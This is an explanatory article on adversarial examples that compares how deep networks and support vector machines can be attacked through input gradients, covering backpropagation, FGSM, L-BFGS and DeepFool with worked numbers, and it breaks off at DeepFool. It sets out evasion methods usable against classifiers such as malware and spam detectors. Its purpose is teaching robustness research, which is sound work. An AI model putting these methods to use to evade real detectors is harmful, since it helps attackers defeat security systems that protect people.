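# Are deep networks easier to attack than support vector machines? Input gradients and adversarial examples

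## Adversarial examples, neural networks and support vector machines

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, even though the model classified the original correctly. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. In one early demonstration, an image-recognition network recognised every photograph in a set correctly but labelled the altered versions "ostrich". Defence is still an open problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

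Deep neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs) both have input gradients, which an attacker can follow towards a mistake. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a model's output with respect to each feature of the input, with the model's weights held fixed. People often claim that deep networks are easier to attack with adversarial examples than older classifiers such as the SVM, usually because backpropagation, the algorithm that trains networks by computing derivatives, can also compute the input gradient. In 2013 two groups independently published attacks that use input gradients. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, the online copy of a 2013 paper, attacked both SVMs and neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concentrated on deep networks.

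### Classifiers, scores and losses

A classifier takes a vector x of d numbers, called features, and returns one label from a fixed set. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, so d = 784. Biggio and colleagues divided every grey level by 255, which puts each feature between 0 and 1.

Most classifiers first compute a real number, the score f(x), and then apply a threshold to it to get the label. With two classes, written −1 and +1, the label is +1 when the score is zero or more and −1 when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. With more than two classes, the classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score, so the boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their scores tie for the highest. The multiclass set-up in *A Selective Overview of Deep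 Learning* (2019) also passes the scores through a softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

An attacker needs the score because a small change to x almost always leaves the label unchanged. The same change moves the score slightly up or down, which shows whether x is moving towards the boundary.

A loss function turns a score and the correct label y into a penalty, and training searches for weights that make the average penalty on the training examples small. The obvious penalty is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that practitioners do not train on it directly because minimising it is NP-hard even for linear rules, and because gradient methods fail on a function that is flat everywhere except where it jumps. They use substitutes that have a slope. SVMs use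 the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), and two-class networks often use the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). For an input of class +1 with a score of 2, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is 0.13; at a score of −1 they are 2 and 1.31. An attacker can use the same losses, but changes the input to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it.

### Feedforward networks

A feedforward neural network computes its score in layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every number in the result:

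h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on up to the score.

A deep network has many such layers. Common choices for σ are the ReLU, max(t, 0), and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Without σ, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Zhao (2026) shows this for two layers in *From Approximation to Emergence*: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single linear map plus an offset.

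Two ReLU units are enough to make a classifier nonlinear. With one feature x, the score ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 equals |x| − 1, which is negative between −1 and 1 and positive outside. Its boundary therefore has two points, while a linear score in one variable has only one. As Zhao notes, ReLU networks of any size are continuous functions made of linear pieces. Within each piece the network is exactly a linear classifier, and a small perturbation may not move the input out of its piece.

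### Support vector machines and kernels

A linear SVM gives an input x the score f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, where ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products wⱼxⱼ. Its decision boundary is a flat surface, or hyperplane, and the Euclidean distance from x to it is |f(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so x lies 4 units from the boundary.

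If one hyperplane separates the two classes in the training data, usually many others do too. The SVM uses the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, state the problem as minimising ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. The constraints keep each point at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the gap between the classes is 2/‖w‖ wide and a shorter w widens it. Real data rarely separate cleanly, so the usual soft-margin version allows points to violate their constraints but penalises the violations. This amounts to minimising the average hinge loss plus a penalty on ‖w‖².

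Training gives a linear SVM that separates its data some resistance to small changes, because no change shorter than the margin can alter how a training point is classified. This is probably the best reason to expect SVMs to be hard to attack. But the guarantee doesn't cover new inputs, and even the widest margin the data allow may be narrow compared with changes that a person would overlook.

Many problems have no useful flat boundary, and for these an SVM needs a kernel. A kernel k(x, z) is a measure of similarity between two inputs that equals their dot product after some map Φ into a new feature space, k(x, z) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(z)⟩. Zhao's example is a circular boundary in the plane, which becomes flat once Φ adds the coordinates x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ to the original x₁ and x₂. The SVM then looks for the widest margin in the feature space. That space may have infinitely many dimensions, but the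 SVM never has to compute in it, because the score needs only kernel values:

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b.

Each training point xᵢ pushes the score towards its own label yᵢ, in proportion to a learned weight αᵢ ≥ 0 and to its similarity to x. Many of the weights are zero. The points with αᵢ > 0 are the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of that edge. A kernel machine is any model, such as a kernel SVM, whose score is a weighted sum of this kind.

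The most common kernel in this literature is the Gaussian, or RBF, kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²). The constant γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Two inputs 2 units apart have a similarity of 0.67 when γ = 0.1 and 0.02 when γ = 1. Because the margin of a kernel SVM lies in feature space, a given margin protects the input less as γ grows. Two inputs half a unit apart are 0.22 apart in feature space when γ = 0.1, but 1.35 apart when γ = 10, close to the maximum of 1.41.

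A kernel SVM and a neural network with one hidden layer both compute a weighted sum of simple nonlinear functions of x. Zhao writes the network as Σ aⱼσ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ). In the SVM, the functions are similarities to fixed training points and training chooses only their weights, whereas training the network also chooses the functions.

### Measuring the change

Write δ for the change, or perturbation, so that the attacked input is x + δ. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly as y. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

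- the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y,
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the attacker's perturbation budget, and
- x + δ is still a legal input, which for an image means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

The definition assumes that no change within the budget ε alters the true class, so researchers who work with images keep ε small.

A budget also needs a norm, a way of measuring size. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest change to any single feature, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. Suppose an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1, about 25 of the 255 grey levels. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8. Another attacker turns seven pixels from black to white. This change has a slightly smaller ℓ2 size, √7 ≈ 2.65, but its ℓ∞ size is 1, ten times as large. An ℓ2 budget of 2.8 allows both attacks, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows only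 the first. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, report that attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits normally look like a slight blur over the whole picture, while a limit on the sum of absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm) produces scattered salt-and-pepper specks.

The choice of norm can bias a comparison between models. A standard SVM widens its margin in the ℓ2 norm. Hofmann and colleagues cite a general result that widening it in the ℓ∞ norm would require penalising the sum of the absolute weights instead of their Euclidean length.

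The two groups of 2013 also set the attacker different tasks. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest δ that produces a chosen wrong label. Biggio and colleagues fixed a budget and pushed the score as far past the boundary as it allowed. They reasoned that a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal, and they prefer a fixed budget for testing security. Searching for the shortest change gives a distance for each input, while fixing the budget gives a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack of a given type and budget.

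### Where the comparison came from

Research on adversarial examples began with spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could get past a linear filter by changing a few words in a message. Biggio and Roli recount that the best words to change were those with the largest weights in the filter. Researchers came to see linear classifiers as weak and to expect nonlinear ones to resist attacks better.

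A 2013 result seemed to confirm that kernel SVMs were robust. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files against an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. They admitted they had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the kernel's nonlinear transformation was hard to invert. The kernel SVM's reputation for robustness at that point came from comparisons with linear classifiers, not with deep networks.

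Biggio and Roli reject the guess. They argue that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for a nonlinear one, and that an attacker does not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient of the score already shows which features to change. Biggio and colleagues, who now included Šrndić and Laskov, followed that gradient to attack linear SVMs, Gaussian-kernel SVMs and neural networks with one hidden layer. They evaded all three, although the basic attack stalled on many inputs to the networks.

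Szegedy and colleagues instead wanted to understand what image networks had learned, and they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see visible changes to the object or its background. The changes were almost invisible. They concluded that for deep networks "the smoothness assumption that underlies many kernel methods does not hold". Under this assumption, every input close enough to a training example gets a high probability of the correct class.

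The experiments behind that sentence cover only one of the two families of model it appears to compare. The paper reports attacks on several neural networks and on plain linear classifiers, but none on kernel machines. The linear classifiers also had adversarial examples, even though a linear score is about as smooth as a function can be. Mathematical smoothness is a weak protection anyway. A Gaussian kernel has derivatives of every order for any γ, yet with a large γ the score can change from one class to the other over a very short distance.

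Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, list SVMs, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers alongside deep networks as models that researchers had fooled. Deep networks are therefore not unique in having adversarial examples. If they are more exploitable, the difference must be in how badly or how easily they can be fooled.

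### Three questions inside one claim

"More exploitable" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Whether an attacker can get a gradient depends on the model and on the attacker's access to it. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so it has no slope to follow. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can differentiate the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs and has to estimate the gradient from repeated queries or compute it on a surrogate, a substitute model trained to imitate the target.

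In a given norm, the distance from an input to the decision boundary depends only on the classifier and the input, not on the attacker's skill or knowledge.

Whether following the gradient reaches that boundary depends on both the model and the search method, so a better search can change the answer.

A simple example shows that the answers can differ. Suppose the input is a single feature, x = 0.6, and the score is f(x) = tanh(1000(x − 0.5)), a one-neuron network whose nonlinearity, tanh, levels off at −1 and +1. The score has a derivative at every point, so the attacker can get a gradient, and the boundary is at 0.5, just 0.1 away. But a computer rounds tanh(100) to exactly 1 and the derivative there to exactly 0, so a gradient attack doesn't move the input at all. The score x − 0.5 gives every input the same label, yet the same attack on that score moves the input across the boundary.

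| Score, at x = 0.6 | Gradient as computed | Distance to boundary | Gradient attack with a budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | succeeds |
| tanh(1000(x − 0.5)) | 0 | 0.1 | fails |
| +1 if x ≥ 0.5, otherwise −1 | no slope to follow | 0.1 | fails |
| x − 0.05 | 1 | 0.55 | fails |

The first three classifiers are equally vulnerable, since exactly the same changes fool each of them, yet the attack works on only one. An attacker who noticed the problem could remove the tanh, follow the slope of 1000(x − 0.5) and cross the boundary immediately. The last classifier has the same gradient as the first but resists the attack because its boundary is out of reach. The size of the gradient alone doesn't determine whether a classifier is vulnerable, because multiplying a score by ten makes its gradient ten times as large without moving the boundary.

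The 0.025% that Šrndić and Laskov reported measures how their search performed. The remark about smoothness concerns distance to the boundary, and the argument from backpropagation concerns access to a gradient. An attack that succeeds with a change of size ε proves that the boundary lies within ε of the input, but a failed attack proves nothing about the distance unless some other argument rules out a better attack. Even a true distance has to be reported with the accuracy on unmodified inputs, because a classifier that labels every image "3" has no boundary to cross but is useless.

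## How backpropagation gives the derivative with respect to the input

Backpropagation computes derivatives, which measure how much a network's output would change if any one number inside the network changed slightly. Training uses the derivatives for the weights. One further multiplication gives the derivatives for the input, which an attacker wants. Both calculations use the chain rule, by which rates of change multiply along a path. If v changes three times as fast as u, and the output changes twice as fast as v, the output changes six times as fast as u.

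### The forward and backward passes

The forward pass computes the score layer by layer, starting from the input h₀ = x. Layer ℓ computes the weighted sums zₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ, then applies σ to them to get hₗ. The last layer has no σ, so its single weighted sum is the score. The computer stores the intermediate numbers for later use.

The backward pass starts at the score and works down. At each layer it produces an error signal gₗ, the vector of derivatives of the score with respect to the weighted sums zₗ. At the last layer this is simply 1, because there the weighted sum is the score. The error signal then gives two results at every layer:

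- **The weight gradient.** The weight in row j and column k of Wₗ multiplies the kth number that enters the layer. Raising that weight by a tiny amount t raises the jth weighted sum by t times that number, and the score moves by the jth entry of gₗ times as much. For all the weights together, the gradient is gₗhₗ₋₁ᵀ, the error signal multiplied by the layer's input.
- **The gradient for the layer below.** Raising the kth number that enters the layer moves every weighted sum, each in proportion to a weight in column k. Adding up the effects on the score gives Wₗᵀgₗ, the error signal multiplied by the transposed weights. Multiplying each entry by the slope of σ at that unit gives gₗ₋₁, and the same two calculations follow one layer down.

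At the first layer, the numbers that enter are the features themselves. The weight gradient there is g₁xᵀ, and one more step back gives the input gradient:

∇ₓf = W₁ᵀg₁.

Biggio and colleagues wrote out the derivative in 2013 for a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Their formula multiplies each hidden unit's incoming weight, slope and outgoing weight, sums these products over the units, and multiplies the sum by the slope of a final sigmoid. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a fast one-step attack and noted that backpropagation efficiently computes the gradient required for it.

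Backpropagation is a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which works on any program built from differentiable steps. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that researchers often cite Linnainmaa's 1970 work as the first published description of reverse-mode differentiation. Speelpenning automated it in 1980, and Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous in machine learning in 1986. Reverse-mode differentiation doesn't require layers, so a programmer can also apply it to the score of a kernel SVM.

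### A worked example

An example network has two features, two ReLU units and no offsets. The input is x = (0.5, 0.4). The first hidden unit has weights (3, −2), the second has weights (−1, 4), and the output weights are (2, −1).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums z₁ | (3·0.5 − 2·0.4, −1·0.5 + 4·0.4) | (0.7, 1.1) |
| Hidden outputs h₁ | both sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone | (0.7, 1.1) |
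| Score | 2·0.7 − 1·1.1 | 0.3 |
| Gradient for the output weights | 1·h₁ | (0.7, 1.1) |
| Error signal g₁ | output weights times the ReLU slopes, (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient for the first unit's weights | 2·(0.5, 0.4) | (1, 0.8) |
| Gradient for the second unit's weights | −1·(0.5, 0.4) | (−0.5, −0.4) |
| Input gradient W₁ᵀg₁ | (3·2 + (−1)·(−1), −2·2 + 4·(−1)) | (7, −8) |

Raising the first feature from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the hidden outputs to (0.73, 1.09) and the score to 0.37. The score rises by 0.07, which is 7 times the change in the feature and confirms the last row. The score is positive, so the label is +1. An attacker who wants the label −1 would lower the first feature and raise the second.

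The first-layer weight gradient has four entries, one for each weight, and the input gradient has two, one for each feature. Backpropagation computes both from the error signal (2, −1), multiplying it by the input to get the weight gradient and by the weights to get the input gradient.

The input gradient depends on which ReLU units are active. At x = (0.2, 0.4), the first unit's weighted sum is −0.2, so the unit outputs 0 and its slope is 0. The error signal becomes (0, −1) and the input gradient becomes (1, −4). The gradient for the first unit's weights is also zero, so a gradient step on this example would not change those weights.

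An attacker can also differentiate the loss. For the logistic loss with label +1, the derivative with respect to the score is −1/(1 + e^f(x)), which is −0.426 at a score of 0.3. The backward pass then starts from −0.426 instead of 1, which multiplies every later derivative by −0.426. The input gradient of the loss at (0.5, 0.4) is about (−2.98, 3.40). It points in the opposite direction from the gradient of the score, (7, −8), because raising the loss means lowering the score of the correct class.

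### What the input gradient costs

In a fully connected layer, the forward pass takes one matrix multiplication and the backward pass takes two, one for the weight gradient and one for the signal to the layer below. Each of these two takes about as much compute as the forward pass, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. An attacker holds the weights fixed and can skip the weight gradients, which leaves one multiplication forward and one back per layer. Computing the score and its input gradient therefore takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, compared with roughly three for a training step.

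The general theory gives a similar figure. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* cites a guarantee that, however many inputs a function has, reverse mode computes the gradient of a single output in less than six times the operations of the function itself. The typical factor is two to three. In the survey's timings on a thermodynamic formula with 50 variables, reverse mode took 1.96 times as long as the formula alone, while numerical differentiation, which changes one variable at a time, took 28.6 times as long. On an MNIST image, changing one pixel at a time would take 785 forward passes, one for the original image and one for each pixel.

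Reverse mode is fast, but it stores intermediate results from the forward pass so that the backward pass can reuse them. In the worst case, the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of operations in the forward pass.

### Why training leaves it out

Training adjusts the weights and treats the examples as fixed data. The backward pass can stop once it has computed the weight gradient of the first layer, because no earlier layer would use the gradient with respect to the input. In a separate count by Epoch AI, the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass in every layer except the first, where it takes the same amount because the input gradient is skipped.

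Software skips the input gradient by default but makes it easy to request. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, every array of numbers has a flag that marks whether it needs a gradient. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the flag is on by default for a model's parameters and off for other arrays, including the input. An attacker turns it on for the input and may turn it off for the weights. PyTorch then records the operations that connect the input to the score and applies the chain rule backwards through them.

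Getting the input gradient while training a deep network takes little extra computation. In a network of 50 equally large layers, a training step takes 149 matrix multiplications: 50 for the forward pass, 50 for the weight gradients and 49 to carry the gradient back to the first layer's output. The input gradient takes one more. It adds proportionally more computation in a shallow network with a huge first layer. One of Epoch AI's test networks takes a 224 × 224 colour image and has over 99% of its weights in the first layer, so the input gradient would take nearly as much computation as another forward pass.

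Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, sped up adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that an attack has perturbed. The usual procedure runs several forward and backward passes to build each perturbation before it updates the weights. Shafahi and colleagues used a single backward pass to compute both the weight gradient, which updated the weights, and the input gradient, which updated the perturbation. They repeated this several times on each batch of images and kept the total number of training steps unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, ordinary training took 780 minutes, their method took between 785 and 816, and training against a conventional attack with seven gradient steps took 5,418.

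The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes another shortcut, YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), which reuses the gradient at the first layer's output for several updates of the input. Each update needs only the first layer, which backpropagation reaches last, so the method avoids many full passes through the network.

### What an attacker needs

To compute W₁ᵀg₁, an attacker needs the network's architecture, its weights and a differentiable path from the raw input to the score. NIST calls full knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters white-box access. The attacker doesn't need the network's training data, whereas computing the input gradient of a kernel SVM requires the support vectors, which are part of its training data, along with their learned weights and the kernel. The SVM's gradient is then a weighted sum of kernel derivatives.

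*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes levels of access between black-box and white-box. Grey-box users see some internal information, such as the activations of some neurons. Users with "de facto white-box" access can run any computation on the model but can't copy its parameters. That is enough for a gradient attack, so keeping the weights on a guarded server doesn't prevent one if the server returns gradients.

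These levels describe an attacker's position, and they apply to an SVM as much as to a network. An attacker can't get gradients directly from a deep network behind a service that returns only labels, but may be able to compute the full gradient of an SVM shipped inside a piece of software. Running a model in PyTorch's inference mode, which records nothing for a backward pass, doesn't protect it against someone who has a copy, because they can run the copy in the default mode.

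Backpropagation also needs a differentiable path to the input, and a single step can break it. Isolated points without a derivative do little harm. ReLU, for example, has no derivative at exactly 0, and PyTorch uses a slope of 0 there. Rounding is worse because its output is flat almost everywhere. PyTorch returns a derivative of 0 for it, as a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.round() gradient* shows. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along the path, so one zero makes the product zero.

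Suppose a step that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 comes before the worked network. The input (0.52, 0.41) becomes (0.5, 0.4), and the score is again 0.3. Automatic differentiation gives an input gradient of (0, 0). But lowering the first feature from 0.52 to 0.44 makes it round to 0.4, which changes the score to −0.4 and flips the label. The attacker can find a useful direction by ignoring the rounding and taking the gradient at the rounded input, which is still (7, −8).

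Text also breaks the path from the output back to the input. A language model converts each word or part of a word into an index, then looks up a vector for that index. Backpropagation gives a gradient for the vector but not for the choice of word, because there is nothing halfway between two entries in a list. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes several ways round this, including attacks that use gradients to decide which word substitutions to try. Malware detectors often use ordinary code that has no derivative to compute features from a file. An attacker can use the gradient to work out how the features should change, but must still build a working file that has those features. Biggio and colleagues point out that removing content from a malicious PDF isn't feasible, and that adding content may change several features together. Both obstacles arise before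 the data reaches the classifier, so they hinder attacks on SVMs and networks alike.

### Uses other than attacks

Researchers also compute input gradients to understand models. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by the size of its entry in the input gradient, which shows where a small change would affect the score most. For the worked network, the map would show a slightly larger value for the second feature (8) than for the first (7). Unless the map kept the signs, it would not show that the two features push the score in opposite directions.

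Network inversion goes further by searching for whole inputs that produce a chosen output. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) presents it as a way to see what a trained network has learned. One family of inversion methods optimises the input directly. Many attackers do the same, but they have to keep the input close to a given starting image.

Auditors have similar reasons to want gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that white-box attacks find failures more efficiently than searches that use only outputs, and so give a better estimate of a system's worst-case behaviour. An organisation that withholds gradients from everyone therefore makes its model harder to test.

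### Whether blocking the gradient would block learning

In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) argue that a network able to learn must also be open to attack, because training and attacking both depend on backpropagation. They studied a defence that makes a network extremely confident in its answers. With the usual multi-class loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to each class's score is the predicted probability minus 1 for the label the loss treats as correct, and the predicted probability for every other class. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, these derivatives are all close to 0 and the attacker gets no usable gradient.

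A targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, avoids the problem. The attacker computes the loss as if that label were correct. The label's predicted probability is close to 0, so the derivative for that class is close to −1, and the backward pass starts from a value far from 0. Katzir and Elovici compare this to shuffling the class labels and starting to retrain. In both cases the loss is high and the gradient is large, as it must be for the network to learn. They conclude that blocking such attacks "will require losing the network's ability to learn".

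The argument holds for the error signal g₁, which appears in both gradients. A defence that forced g₁ to zero throughout training would stop the first layer from learning. But the last step of the calculation differs. Training uses g₁xᵀ and the attacker uses W₁ᵀg₁, and either can be zero when the other is not. In the rounding example, the input gradient was (0, 0), but the rounding came before the first layer and left every weight gradient intact, so the network could still train normally.

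A network can start learning even when its score does not depend on the input. If a network has two ReLU units with identical input weights and with output weights of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, so the score is 0 for every input and the input gradient is zero everywhere. But at any input x where the units are active, the score's gradient is x with respect to the first unit's weights and −x with respect to the second's. A single training step on such an input makes the units differ, and the score begins to depend on the input.

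Training needs weight gradients while the weights are still changing, but an attacker needs the input gradient of the finished model. After training, the model's owner can add a rounding step or change the output in some other way without undoing what the model has learned. Katzir and Elovici end by suggesting that researchers look for ways to train a network first and impede its ability to learn afterwards. If that is possible, a defender can block the gradient without giving up learning.

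A classifier can learn without using its input gradient, or without having a useful one. A kernel SVM learns its weights αᵢ by solving an optimisation problem that never uses the input gradient, although the finished score has one. A decision tree learns despite having no useful input gradient. Rounding inside a network does interfere with training, but there is a standard workaround. The blog post *Why Autograd Needs Floats, Not Ints* describes how it is used to train networks that will later run on rounded weights. The forward pass rounds, and the backward pass uses 1 in place of the slope of the rounding step.

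An attacker can use the same substitution, so blocking the gradient is hard in practice. Someone who has the weights can replace an awkward step, start the backward pass from a different point or avoid differentiating with respect to the input at all. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes small adversarial perturbations directly from a trained network's parameters, using a linear approximation instead of input gradients, and then uses ordinary weight gradients to train networks to resist them. On MNIST, for changes of up to 2% of the input's ℓ2 norm, the resulting networks matched ones trained against a three-step gradient attack. They did worse for larger changes. White-box attacks are hard to block, on a network or an SVM, because the attacker has the whole function and can analyse it in any way that works.

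## Turning the input gradient into an adversarial example

The input gradient gives the effect of changing each feature separately. An attacker has to change many features together within a budget, and the best combination depends on the norm used to measure it. When the change is very small, a short calculation finds the best combination. For larger changes the attacker has to search, and since 2013 researchers have developed several search algorithms that use the gradient in different ways.

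### The best small step

For a small change δ, the score is close to its first-order expansion:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f·δ.

Here ∇f is the input gradient at x, and ∇f·δ is the sum, over all features, of each feature's gradient entry times the change in that feature. To push a positive score below zero, an attacker looks for the δ that makes this sum as negative as possible.

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change each feature independently by up to ε. To lower the score the most, the attacker decreases features with positive gradient entries by ε and increases those with negative entries by ε, which gives δ = −ε·sign(∇f). Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of the feature's gradient entry, so the total decrease is ε‖∇f‖₁, where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of these absolute values.

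An ℓ2 budget limits the combined change to all features, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, so a larger change to one leaves less for the rest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of ∇f·δ is at most ‖∇f‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches this limit only when δ is parallel to the gradient. The best change therefore points directly against the gradient and lowers the score by ε‖∇f‖₂.

Both results follow from Hölder's inequality, by which the largest possible fall is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are duals of each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Dividing the score by the dual norm gives the smallest change that brings the linear approximation to zero. In the two-feature network from the previous section, the score at (0.5, 0.4) is 0.3 and the gradient is (7, −8), so the figures are:

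| Norm of the budget | Best change | Fall in the score | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | every feature moves by ε | (7 + 8)ε = 15ε | 0.3/15 = 0.02 |
| ℓ2 | δ points against the gradient | √(7² + 8²)ε = 10.6ε | 0.3/10.6 = 0.028 |
| ℓ1 | only the second feature moves | 8ε | 0.3/8 = 0.0375 |

An ℓ∞ step with ε = 0.03 moves the input to (0.47, 0.43). The hidden outputs become 0.55 and 1.25, so the score is 2·0.55 − 1.25 = −0.15 and the label flips. An ℓ2 step of the same size barely crosses the boundary, with a score of −0.02.

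The ℓ∞ step changes the score by exactly the predicted 0.45, because a ReLU network is linear until one of its units switches on or off. At ε = 0.14 the first unit switches off and the gradient becomes (1, −4), so the score then falls more slowly. At ε = 0.2 the expansion predicts a score of −2.7, but the true score is −2.1. The attack still works in this network, but in a large one a step may switch many units, so the gradient at the start can predict the final score poorly.

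The step is also weaker because pixel values must stay within their legal range. Most pixels of an MNIST image are black, and the attacker can't darken them even where the gradient points that way. Language models have gradients too, but text is discrete, which makes adversarial examples harder to search for.

### Box-constrained L-BFGS

To find the shortest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the label, which has no slope to follow, with a loss. They looked for the δ that minimises

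c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps the change short, the second pushes the classifier towards t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. They solved the problem with a version of L-BFGS that keeps each variable within set limits. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. They repeated the search with different values of c to find the shortest change that worked. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, in the input, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the search gives only an upper limit on the true distance.

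On MNIST they measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σδⱼ²/784), with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the average distortion that made each model misclassify all its training images, next to the errors that random Gaussian noise caused. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Model | Test error | Average minimum distortion | Errors with noise of 0.1 | Errors with noise of 0.3 |
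|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear softmax, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear softmax, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder features with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

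Fooling the smaller two-layer network took a distortion of 0.058 per pixel, an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. Gaussian noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The network is therefore very stable in almost every direction but fails in a few that the gradient helps to find.

The linear classifier with the weakest weight decay needed a change of 0.062, between the values for the two networks. It was about as easy to fool as they were, even though it has no hidden layers. It also resisted noise, misclassifying 5.0% of images with noise of 0.1, compared with 6.7% of clean training images. Stronger weight decay made the linear classifiers harder to fool but less accurate. The networks may be even easier to fool than the table shows, because the search may have missed shorter changes. For a linear softmax classifier, the loss is convex, so the search comes close to the true distances.

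### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS is slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it at more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took 0.18 seconds on the same network because it needs only one gradient:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓloss).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the ℓ∞-bounded step that most increases the first-order approximation of the loss for the correct label. In a two-class model, using the score instead of the loss gives the same step. Unlike L-BFGS, FGSM works within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

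FGSM is exact for logistic regression because the model is linear. The gradient has the same signs at every input, so no other change within the budget can raise the loss further, apart from the effect of limits on pixel values. FGSM is also exact for the score of a linear SVM. In the paper's best-known example, an image network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the perturbed copy "gibbon" with 99.3%.

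FGSM's speed made it practical to generate new adversarial examples throughout training, which had been too slow with L-BFGS. But FGSM is less accurate because it moves every pixel by the full ε even when a smaller change would fool the model. It also uses the gradient at the original image for the whole step, although a nonlinear model's gradient can change along the way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets, FGSM could not fool the classifier on all the images, even with a very large ε.

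### DeepFool

DeepFool returns to the search for the shortest change, but accepts any wrong label. For a linear classifier the answer is a formula. The shortest ℓ2 change goes straight to the hyperplane:

δ = −(f(x)/‖w‖²)w.

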